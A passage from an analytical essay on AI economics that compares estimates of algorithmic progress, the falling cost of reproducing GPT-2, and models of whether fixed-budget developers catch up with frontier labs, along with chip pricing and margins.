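*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several direct estimates of algorithmic progress, which can be used to check the residual. The best known comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in pre-training, the first and largest round of training, halved every 8.4 months. The table converts the estimates to yearly factors.

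| What stays fixed | Fall in compute or price per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance in pre-training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Score on a hard science test, price of running open-weight models, hardware gains removed | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |

The central values agree well, but the intervals are so wide that a projection soon becomes useless. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the operations needed to match it halved every 8.4 months, they would fall 32-fold in three and a half years, and the rental cost would fall from $44 million to $1.4 million. At the ends of the 95% interval, the cost would be $5.8 million or $70,000. Even this range depends on a trend measured up to 2023 having continued.

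Most of these figures measure how well a model predicts text or labels images. Test scores tend to give faster rates. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found for a modest exam score works out at roughly sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They model a score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

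where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

This scale gives "repeating a known model" a definition that doesn't depend on a single test. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, for example, has a capability of 1.66, just above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. Using the scale, Ho and colleagues estimate faster gains in algorithmic efficiency than earlier work did, though they call their results broadly consistent with it. But two models with the same overall capability can have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their place on the scale predicts, and worse on one that involves images.

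A more serious objection is that there may be no single rate to measure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9-fold because they overlap.

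The large gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs across different amounts of compute. Before Transformers, developers used LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 compute levels, the estimated factor was 77. The other change that mattered more at larger scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Together, this rule and the switch to Transformers account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

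The models tested had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models rest on a very long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a developer with a small budget has benefited much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates imply. The measured rate also depends on the starting point, since progress can look exponential against an LSTM but is close to zero against an early Transformer.

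The 22,000-fold figure may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's 2025 argument that efficient methods and large budgets tended to arrive at the same time, which could have inflated the estimate about tenfold. Correcting for this would lower the yearly gain over those eleven years only from about 2.5-fold to 2-fold.

Small developers can still contribute to this progress, even if large ones benefit more from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that limits on researchers' compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own.

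### GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2 is a good test case because Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has repeated it cheaply and published the details. He runs nanochat, a project for training small language models on a single machine with eight GPUs. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy puts the original cost at about $43,000 and his own at about $73. He judges the models by their CORE score, which combines 22 evaluations. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and his model 0.2585.

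The 2019 figure assumes 32 "TPU v3 chips" running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, which comes to $43,008, but "chips" should be "devices". According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, OpenAI used 256 cores. TechTarget gives eight cores and four chips per TPU device, so OpenAI used 32 devices containing 128 chips. The total is still correct because $8 is the hourly price of a device, as Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) confirms. The same confusion between chips and devices led to an estimate of $245,000 for another model, XLNet, in one widely shared post, when the correct figure was about $61,000.

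The 168 hours are harder to confirm, because OpenAI never disclosed how long training took. Grover-Mega, another 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, trained for two weeks at a cost of $25,000. Synced reports that this training was priced at $0.30 per core-hour, which implies about 250 cores. If GPT-2 also trained for two weeks, its training cost $86,000 at the full price of $1 per core-hour.

For the 2026 figure, a copy of the nanochat documentation on Mintlify lists a run of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that took 10,949 seconds, or 3.04 hours. At about $3 an hour each, eight H100s cost $73 for that time. The run reached 50% of the chips' peak speed.

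Cottier and colleagues put a TPU v3 chip at 12% of an H100's speed in the same number format, which allows a direct comparison of the hardware.

| | 2019 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 128 TPU v3 chips | 8 H100s |
| Price per hour | $256 | $24 |
| Training time | 168 hours (assumed) | 3.04 hours |
| Cost | $43,008 | $73 |
| Peak speed, all chips | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
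| Peak operations per dollar | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Peak operations paid for | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The cost of repeating GPT-2 fell 589-fold. A dollar of hardware rental bought 5.6 times as many peak operations in 2026, and the training run needed 106 times fewer of them. On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 27% of the fall (ln 5.6 / ln 589), or 24% if the original run took two weeks. With cheaper hardware alone, repeating GPT-2 would still have cost about $7,700.

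The measured rates for chips give somewhat higher shares:

| Growth in compute per dollar | Gain over seven years | Share of the 589-fold fall | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 6.3-fold | 29% | 94-fold |
| 40% a year | 10.5-fold | 37% | 56-fold |
| 49% a year | 16-fold | 44% | 36-fold |

The lowest rate fits this case best. A 5.6-fold gain over seven years is 28% a year, or about 32% after inflation if consumer prices rose by a quarter. The 49% rate depends heavily on Blackwell chips, which Karpathy didn't use. Rental prices also include the provider's margin, so the 5.6-fold gain does not reflect only changes in technology.

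A 2024 run shows that hardware mattered more at first. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers Karpathy's earlier attempt, made five years after the original on the same type of eight-H100 machine at $28 an hour. The article calls the machine the main source of the savings because the hourly bill had fallen almost 90%. But eight H100s have only about half the combined peak speed of 128 TPU v3 chips, so compute per dollar had risen 4.8-fold rather than ninefold. This increase explains 38% of the fall from $43,000 to $672. The lower hourly price explains 7% of the further fall to $73, and the rest came from finishing in 3 hours instead of 24 on the same chips.

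The cost kept falling after January. GitHub's *nanochat* page lists a 2.02-hour run in March 2026 that cost about $48. Most of the improvement came from switching to a better training dataset, which cut the time by 27%. An earlier move to 8-bit arithmetic had saved 4%. The page also gives a cost of about $15 on spot instances, which are spare machines that the provider can take back at any time. Comparing that price with the ordinary 2019 price would exaggerate the fall.

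Seven years of halving every 8.4 months would have reduced the number of operations about 1,000-fold. The 106-fold reduction corresponds to a halving every 12.5 months, which is slower than the 8.4-month estimate but inside its 95% interval. The reduction includes any rise in utilisation since 2019, so the algorithmic part may be smaller. Gundlach and colleagues would also predict slow progress, because the training run is small and GPT-2 was already a Transformer. However, the gains they report for individual components are too small to explain a 106-fold reduction, which suggests that much of it came from better data and careful tuning.

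The $73 excludes the runs used to find the recipe. Contributors to nanochat compete to pass GPT-2's CORE score as quickly as possible, so their models may match GPT-2 less well on anything CORE doesn't test. For both reasons, the fall in cost looks larger than it would for a developer starting from nothing.

### How many developers cross a line

The access effect should increase the number of developers above a fixed level. The most-used count is Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale, which had grown to 33 by mid-2025. Better algorithms don't lower the cost of reaching this threshold, because it is defined by the amount of compute used. The count can rise only through cheaper compute or bigger budgets, and bigger budgets account for most of the increase.

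If compute per dollar grew by 30% to 49% a year, it would have risen 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold between GPT-4's release and mid-2025. A developer on a constant budget could then reach 10²⁵ FLOP only if that budget could already buy 4 to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in early 2023, about half of what it needed. If spending on frontier training runs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023, it would have risen sevenfold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, budget growth would account for about 70% to 77% of the increase in the training compute developers could buy. This split is rough because newcomers' budgets may have grown at a different rate.

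According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, the first two models above 10²³ FLOP were DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and the next at a similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. By 2025, 33 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold 100 times higher. Over those eight years, cheaper chips would have increased the compute a fixed budget could buy by a factor of 8 to 24, so developers had to cover the rest by spending more.

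The count is also imprecise. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates made this way are typically off by a factor of 2.2, so the model could fall below the threshold. The count also leaves out developers that matched GPT-4 with fewer operations, which is the most likely way for a small developer to match it. To isolate the effect of cheaper hardware, a researcher would have to hold each developer's spending at its 2023 level, but few developers publish what they spend.

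## Comparing a fixed budget with a growing one

A developer who reproduces GPT-2 for $73 has caught up with OpenAI as it was in 2019, but OpenAI's budgets have grown enormously since then. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, presents a simple model comparing a fixed budget with a growing one. In the model, two developers start out equal and both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, but only the frontier developer raises its spending every year.

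### The loss gap

The model assumes that a language model's loss depends on its effective compute C as follows:

L(C) = A C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the loss that training cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The first term is the removable loss, and α sets how fast it falls. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7, values from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and training text.

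Effective compute grows through three yearly factors: hardware (g_h = 1.4), algorithms (g_a = 2.8) and the frontier developer's spending (g_i = 3.57). The spending factor is a remainder. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022, and dividing that by 1.4 leaves 3.57. After t years, the two developers have

fixed budget: C₀ (g_h g_a)^t

growing budget: C₀ (g_h g_a g_i)^t

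L₀ cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other:

gap(t) = A C₀^(−α) × [(g_h g_a)^(−αt) − (g_h g_a g_i)^(−αt)]

With a starting budget of $1,000 and 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, C₀ is 10²⁰ FLOP and both developers start with a removable loss of 0.85. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, which cuts its removable loss by 19% annually. The frontier developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, which cuts its removable loss by 34% annually.

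At first the frontier developer pulls ahead. But it soon has so little loss left to remove that its 34% amounts to less than the other developer's 19%, and the gap starts to narrow. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i)

With the values above, this is 0.658/0.197, or 3.3 years.

| Year | Frontier developer's compute advantage | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, growing budget | Gap |
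|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The starting budget affects the height of the peak but not its date. Gundlach and colleagues apply this to GPT-2, which they think cost $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019. The frontier's advantage over developers who still spend that much should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

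The loss gap peaks when the frontier developer has 70 times as much effective compute as the other. If the frontier developer starts with a larger lead than that, the gap only shrinks. For example, if the frontier developer starts with $1 million instead of $1,000, the gap falls from 0.56 to 0.10 in ten years.

The last row of the table is unrealistic, because a $1,000 budget that grows 3.57-fold a year reaches $110 trillion after twenty years, roughly the annual output of the world economy. But ending spending growth earlier would hardly change the result. If the frontier developer stopped raising its budget after year five, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Even unlimited spending could raise the gap only to 0.10, the removable loss the fixed-budget developer has left.

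### How much cheaper hardware contributes

The same formula can separate the contribution of chips from that of algorithms. Setting g_h to 1 keeps the price of compute constant, and setting g_a to 1 stops algorithmic progress. The frontier developer's spending grows 3.57-fold a year in every row.

| Gains that both developers share | Year of the peak | Gap at the peak | Gap in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
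| Hardware and algorithms | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Algorithms only | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hardware only | 7.9 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Neither | Never | – | 0.73 |

Cheaper hardware helps the smaller developer, cutting the gap in year ten by about 40% when added to algorithmic progress. But on its own it barely starts to close the gap within a decade, and half of the original 0.85 remains in year ten. Anyone who expects falling chip prices alone to produce convergence is relying on the third row.

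The gap in year ten depends far more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the disputed rate of chip improvement. Changing the chip rate from 1.4 to 1.3 or 1.49, the ends of the measured range, gives a gap of 0.10 or 0.08. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, gives a gap anywhere from 0.17 to 0.03.

### A shrinking gap and a growing lag

While the loss gap shrinks, the fixed-budget developer falls further behind in time. It reaches the frontier's year-t level in year s, when the two have had the same effective compute:

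(g_h g_a)^s = (g_h g_a g_i)^t

s = t × ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a) = 1.93t

The exponent α cancels, so this result holds for any measure that depends only on effective compute. The fixed-budget developer matches the frontier's year-five model in year 9.7, a wait of 4.7 years, and its year-ten model in year 19.3, a wait of 9.3 years. With hardware gains alone, s would be 4.8t, and the developer would not match the year-ten model until year 48.

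In year ten, the fixed-budget developer is where the frontier was in year 5.2, so it appears to be 4.8 years behind, but it will need another 9.3 years to reach the frontier's year-ten level. Comparisons of models on sale today usually measure the lag looking backwards, which understates the wait if budgets keep diverging.

The growing lag also matters for dangerous capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period when only large developers have a capability and regulators can focus on a few firms. In their model, this window is longer for capabilities that the frontier reaches later. They also see a risk that a small group could gather power during that time.

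### How the exponent changes the result

The value α = 0.155 has a complicated history. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explain how it follows from two other exponents. In the Chinchilla fit, one part of the loss falls with model size to the power 0.339 and another with the amount of training text to the power 0.285. For a developer who divides compute in the best way, the exponent for compute is their product divided by their sum:

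0.339 × 0.285 / (0.339 + 0.285) = 0.155

That fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published numbers biased the predictions. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. With the corrected numbers, the exponent for compute rises to 0.178, so convergence comes slightly earlier.

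Other studies found lower exponents. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated 0.057 in an influential 2020 study. Pearce and Song could roughly reproduce that value from Chinchilla's results by using only small models, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and assuming that loss can fall to zero, which is a good reason to distrust it. The value of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in their study of algorithmic progress is harder to dismiss. They cite another group that found 0.092 to 0.106 with the same way of splitting text into tokens.

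| Exponent | Where it comes from | Year of the peak | Gap in year ten, as a share of the starting removable loss | Year in which the gap has halved from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | Kaplan's 2020 fit | 9.1 | 24% | 25 |
| 0.093 | Small Transformers, 2025 | 5.6 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.155 | Chinchilla as published | 3.3 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.178 | Chinchilla corrected | 2.9 | 8% | 8 |

The peak gap is 24% of the starting removable loss in every row, because the exponent changes only the timing. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years with Kaplan's exponent, slightly later than their formula implies, and say that their conclusions don't depend much on such variations. That is right about the eventual outcome, but the difference between 0.093 and 0.178 is considerable for a developer planning the next ten years.

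### What a small difference in loss means

Loss is logarithmic, so a gap of 0.20 means the weaker model assigns the correct token, on average (geometric mean), 82% of the probability that the stronger model does. At a gap of 0.09, the figure is 92%.

To make the loss gap more concrete, Gundlach and colleagues ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. The observer sees the probability each model gave to every token and stops once the chance of a mistake falls to 5%. The expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the loss gap, or about 13 when the gap peaks, 30 in year ten and 220 in year twenty.

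They take the rising numbers as evidence of convergence, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. A human reader, who doesn't see the probabilities, would need much more text, so whether there is convergence depends on who is judging.

An average over all text can also hide differences in rare skills. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and a model that has learned the rules has a loss 3 units lower on each of those tokens than a model that hasn't. Their average losses then differ by only 0.003, a thirtieth of the gap in year ten, even though only one of them can do arithmetic.

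### Which measures converge

Fogelson and Brown later worked with the same three researchers on a more general question: for which measures of capability does a fixed budget eventually catch up? Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure P(C) that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the other's by a smaller factor a. The measure converges if

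P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0

for every starting level and every pair of growth rates with b > a > 1.

Any measure with an upper limit passes this test. The fixed-budget developer's compute also grows without end, so both scores climb towards the same limit and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. This generalises the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues described. Loss also passes, because it can't fall below L₀.

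Measures without an upper limit are more interesting. Fogelson and colleagues prove that such a measure converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, take logarithms of the two amounts of compute:

log(b^t C₀) = t log b + log C₀

log(a^t C₀) = t log a + log C₀

The difference between these two lines grows every year, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. The gap in log log C therefore approaches a constant, which is ln 1.93, or 0.66, with the growth rates used above. For a measure proportional to log C, the gap grows linearly, and for one that grows as a power of C, it grows exponentially.

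The theorem assumes that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually either only increases or only decreases. This rules out a capability that arrives in rare, sudden jumps. Such a capability could grow very slowly overall and still leave the fixed-budget developer a full step behind after each jump.

The classification still holds if compute grows as a power of time (for example, t³ for one developer and t² for the other) instead of exponentially, but convergence takes longer. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even slower growth could give different results.

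These theorems describe limiting behavior, which can take a very long time to appear. For log log C, starting from 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap is 0.19 after ten years and still only 0.53 after a century, so within any planning horizon a measure on the borderline behaves like one that diverges.

### Accuracy and error rate

The same skill can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Fogelson and colleagues show this with an answer that consists of T tokens, all of which must be right. If ℓ is the removable loss, the chance of getting one token right is roughly e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all of them right is

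accuracy = e^(−ℓT)

When errors are rare, the error rate is about ℓT, so it falls with the same power of compute as the loss. Halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α), or about 90, times as much compute. The next table applies this to the two developers from the first table, for five-token answers.

| Year | Accuracy, fixed budget | Accuracy, growing budget | Gap in points | Errors, fixed against growing |
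|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 58% | 35 | 1.8 times as many |
| 10 | 60% | 93% | 33 | 6 times as many |
| 20 | 94% | 99.9% | 6 | 50 times as many |
| 30 | 99.3% | 99.998% | 0.7 | 370 times as many |

Accuracy converges because it cannot exceed 100%. The number of nines in the accuracy has no limit, so the frontier developer keeps improving on that measure indefinitely. A student checking homework will hardly notice the difference between 99.3% and 99.998%, but a bank that processes a million payments a day would get about 7,400 wrong with the less accurate model and 20 with the more accurate one.

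Accuracy also converges later than loss. The loss gap peaks after 3.3 years, but the accuracy gap peaks at 40 points in about year seven. With 50-token answers, it peaks at 76 points in about year 14. The peak in the original model is therefore a poor guide to when users will see the gap narrow, especially on long tasks. The calculation treats errors as independent, but a real system may correct some of its mistakes, which would make the accuracy gap peak earlier.

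Gundlach and colleagues found the same delay with another method. They fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and then required several right answers in a row. The more answers a task required, the longer the large developer kept its advantage. In their results, however, the peak advantage shrank as tasks got longer, because no model in their data scored above 80%, which caps the score on a five-answer task at 0.8⁵, or 33%.

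The appropriate measure depends on the consequences of errors. For misbehaviour by AI systems, frequency alone may mislead because harm, unlike frequency, has no upper bound. If the share of cases in which a model misbehaves halves every year, but increasing capability triples the damage per case each year, the expected harm still grows by 50% a year.

### Fixed tasks and task length

Task length is the best-known unbounded measure of AI capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. If a task has n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the longest task with a success rate of q has about

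n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, a system completes 69-step tasks half the time, and cutting the error rate to 0.1% lengthens this to 690 steps. Each improvement in reliability that accuracy barely registers therefore multiplies the length of the tasks.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. They use slightly different growth rates from the original model (1.36 for hardware and 3.0 for spending), which means that the fixed-budget developer moves along the same path at 55% of the frontier's speed. Both start level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. Their published code gives these results:

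| | September 2026 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, frontier | 6.3 hours | 14,000 hours |
| 50% time horizon, fixed budget | 1 hour | 68 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | 83% | 99.97% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 49% | 97% |

By 2033 the two developers are almost equal on one-hour tasks, but the one with the growing budget can take on seven years of full-time work, while the one with the fixed budget can take on less than two weeks. The gap peaks at 34 points around September 2026 on one-hour tasks, and at 47 points more than a year later on four-hour tasks. Fogelson and colleagues call the curves stylised estimates and don't offer them as forecasts. METR noted in its paper that growth since 2024 may have been faster than the long-run trend.

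The formula assumes that task length rises as a power of compute, but this is not certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

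The largest models fell below the line, which could mean that the measure levels off. Whitfill and colleagues suggest the cause could instead be that developers trained the bigger Llama models on the same text as the small ones, which made the extra compute less effective than it could have been. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Many of the time horizons are estimated from benchmark scores, and two model families are a small sample. The evidence favours divergence on task length, but Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive.

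### Running a model instead of training one

Convergence is much faster for most people, who only want to use a good model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user with a fixed budget per generated token. By the slowest estimate they found, inference prices fall ninefold a year, so they conclude that the size of the model this user can afford to run grows ninefold a year.

A model nine times as large needs about 81 times the training compute, because the training text should grow in proportion to the model. Better algorithms multiply this by 2.8, so the user's model improves as if its training compute grew 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. A user who starts a million times behind could run the frontier model after about five years, after which the gap is zero.

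Cheaper chips account for only 15% of the ninefold fall in prices, on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from software, smaller models and price competition. The fall also depends on other developers training those models and making them available. This is a strong argument that access will spread, but it doesn't show whether small developers will be able to train competitive models themselves.

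Users can also spend more on each question, for example by letting a model try many times and picking the best answer. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the usual measure, the share of problems solved in k attempts, has an upper limit, so users' scores converge even if one user's budget grows exponentially faster than another's.

### Reinforcement learning

The argument that losses will converge depends on a fixed target. As models get better at predicting human text, what they have left to learn becomes rarer and less valuable. Gundlach and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, may break this pattern. A system that practises on ever harder problems has no fixed L₀ to approach, so the first formula in this section does not apply to it.

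METR suggests that this kind of training could explain the faster growth in task length since 2024, and that it may use compute more efficiently than the first round of training. That efficiency would help small developers as well. In their study of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If everyone can use it, a tenfold gain saves the fixed-budget developer 1.7 years and the frontier developer only 0.9 years.

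The objection therefore means that the gap isn't guaranteed to close, but not that it will widen. Loss is now a poor measure for practical purposes, and a forecast should use performance on the tasks that people want done.

### Competition in which only rank counts

In games, researchers often measure a player's strength on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the chance that player i beats player j is

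γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

and γ is each player's strength. Studies of several board games found that strength grows as a power of training compute. Suppose that ten times the compute doubles it. After ten years at the growth rates above, the fixed-budget developer would win 98% of games against an opponent who had stayed at the starting level, but only 2% against the frontier developer.

Developers' win rates converge against a fixed opponent but diverge against the leader. The leader can keep winning even after its lead has become too small to measure in any other way. Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover rewards based purely on rank, since these depend on several developers' compute at once.

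This objection is serious where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in cyber conflict. It is weak for translation or medical advice, where a user benefits from a good answer whether or not a better one exists. It is also weaker in some games, where returns to compute diminish as players approach perfect play, so the leader's advantage may not keep growing.

### Algorithms that are not fully shared

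In the model, both developers benefit fully from algorithmic progress, which is probably its most important weakness. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft gets as much from a given amount of compute as small developers get from 60 times as much. DeepSeek's advantage is only 2.3-fold. A constant disadvantage delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. At 3.9-fold growth a year, a small developer makes up a factor of 60 in three years and a factor of 2.3 in about seven months.

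The same data suggest that shared progress is substantial. Using results on an exam, Mertens and colleagues estimate that it contributed a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, after accounting for each developer's own advantage. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, slightly more than the 2.8 in the model.

A larger problem is that good algorithms may help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from their experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers that a developer working at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only 20-fold from algorithms in ten years, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware. That is about 35% a year instead of 180%. If the fixed-budget developer gained 35% a year from algorithms and the frontier developer gained 180%, the loss gap would peak at 0.41 and still be 0.30 in year ten. The fixed-budget developer would take 4.1t years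 to reach the frontier's year-t level, instead of 1.9t.

A developer with 10²⁰ FLOP would not do quite so badly. The experiments behind the estimate also used very small models, and the evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8 figure, tested whether the exponents had changed over time and found negligible change. Fogelson and colleagues reply that unequal gains only amount to a higher g_i, so bounded measures still converge. This is correct for the long run, but the dispute is about what happens over decades.

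Algorithmic progress may also depend on the leaders' spending. In the theory that Whitfill and colleagues use, this progress comes from experiments, and its pace is proportional to the growth of the compute available for them. If the frontier developer stops raising its budget after five years, compute for experiments grows only as fast as chips improve, and algorithmic progress slows from 2.8-fold to about 1.2-fold a year for every developer. This slowdown could leave the fixed-budget developer further behind. The gap in year ten would be 0.12, compared with 0.09 if the leader had kept raising its budget and 0.06 if it had stopped but algorithms had kept improving at the old pace.

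Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research more than the number or quality of researchers does, and they acknowledge that others dispute this.

### Convergence that comes too late

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap on a bounded measure normally widens before it narrows, and that it may take a long time to narrow. In the calculations above, the gap peaks after anywhere from three years, for loss, to 14 years, for the accuracy of long answers. A firm that loses its customers in year five gains nothing from reaching equal accuracy in year 30. Similarly, export controls on chips only delay the restricted country on bounded measures, but a ten-year delay may be all that their supporters want.

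The length of the wait also depends on whether the leader can keep paying. Exponential spending needs revenue that grows about as fast, which customers will provide only if they value each further improvement. If their tasks are bounded and they become content with cheap models, the leader's revenue stops growing and so does its compute advantage. If they keep paying more for longer tasks or fewer errors, the spending can continue, and developers' results on those measures don't converge. Fogelson and colleagues therefore single out revenue from AI systems as an especially important measure of capability and call for more research on how it changes with compute.

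## Finding out what each developer really pays

The comparison of a fixed budget with a growing one assumed that both developers pay the same price for compute. When their prices differ, the ratio between them becomes

compute ratio = (leader's spending / follower's spending) × (follower's price / leader's price)

If a follower has a thousandth of the leader's budget and pays three times as much per operation, it gets one three-thousandth of the leader's compute. If it keeps paying three times as much and the price of compute halves every two years, the higher price adds a little over three years to the follower's wait. The wait keeps growing only if the follower's price falls more slowly than the leader's.

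When chips become cheaper to make, the saving passes through other firms before it reaches a small developer. The chipmaker can keep it as profit, and a cloud company that designs its own chips can spend it on its own models. A large customer can secure low prices for years with a long contract. Small developers mostly rent by the hour at the current market price.

### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company has paid for making the goods it sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Since

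price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

its customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. If prices only had to cover those costs and Nvidia's $9.2 billion of operating expenses, they would fall about threefold, which is worth three to four years of progress at the measured rates.

Nvidia's margin affects how fast prices fall only when it changes, and it has changed little. It was about 72% in the year to January 2024 and 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025. The rise from 73.4% to 74.8% made prices 5.6% higher for a given production cost, which is small compared with the yearly gain of 30% to 49% in compute per dollar.

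Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71% to 72% in the next quarter, because it is absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs on orders it has already accepted. The lower margin therefore doesn't mean that Nvidia is passing on savings. If its prices stay the same, a margin of 71.5% means that costs per dollar of sales have risen by 13%. Nvidia plans new prices for its next financial year, which starts around the end of January 2027. Customers who ordered early keep the old prices, and later customers will probably pay more.

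Some buyers seem to have less protection. Omni's *Källor*, a Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that suppliers of data-centre graphics cards regularly raise prices by as much as 45% after signing a contract. This could be consistent with Nvidia's account if server makers or resellers are raising the prices. A buyer with a fixed budget who accepts a 45% increase gets 31% fewer chips.

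### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Epoch AI's sales data show how much the choice of chip matters. The late-2025 scores below compare each chip's performance per dollar with that of an H100 at its 2025 price. The H20 is a slower Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

| Chip | Who pays this price | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 |
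| Nvidia GB300 | Nvidia's customers | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Nvidia's customers | 1.76 |
| Nvidia H100 | Nvidia's customers | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | Nvidia's customers in China | 0.32 |

Google appears to get 2.5 times as much for its money as a company that buys GB300s. Epoch AI warns that pricing TPU and Trainium chips near procurement cost makes them look better than they should in comparisons with Nvidia's chips. This is a flaw when estimating what outsiders can buy, but procurement cost is the right price to use when estimating what Google pays.

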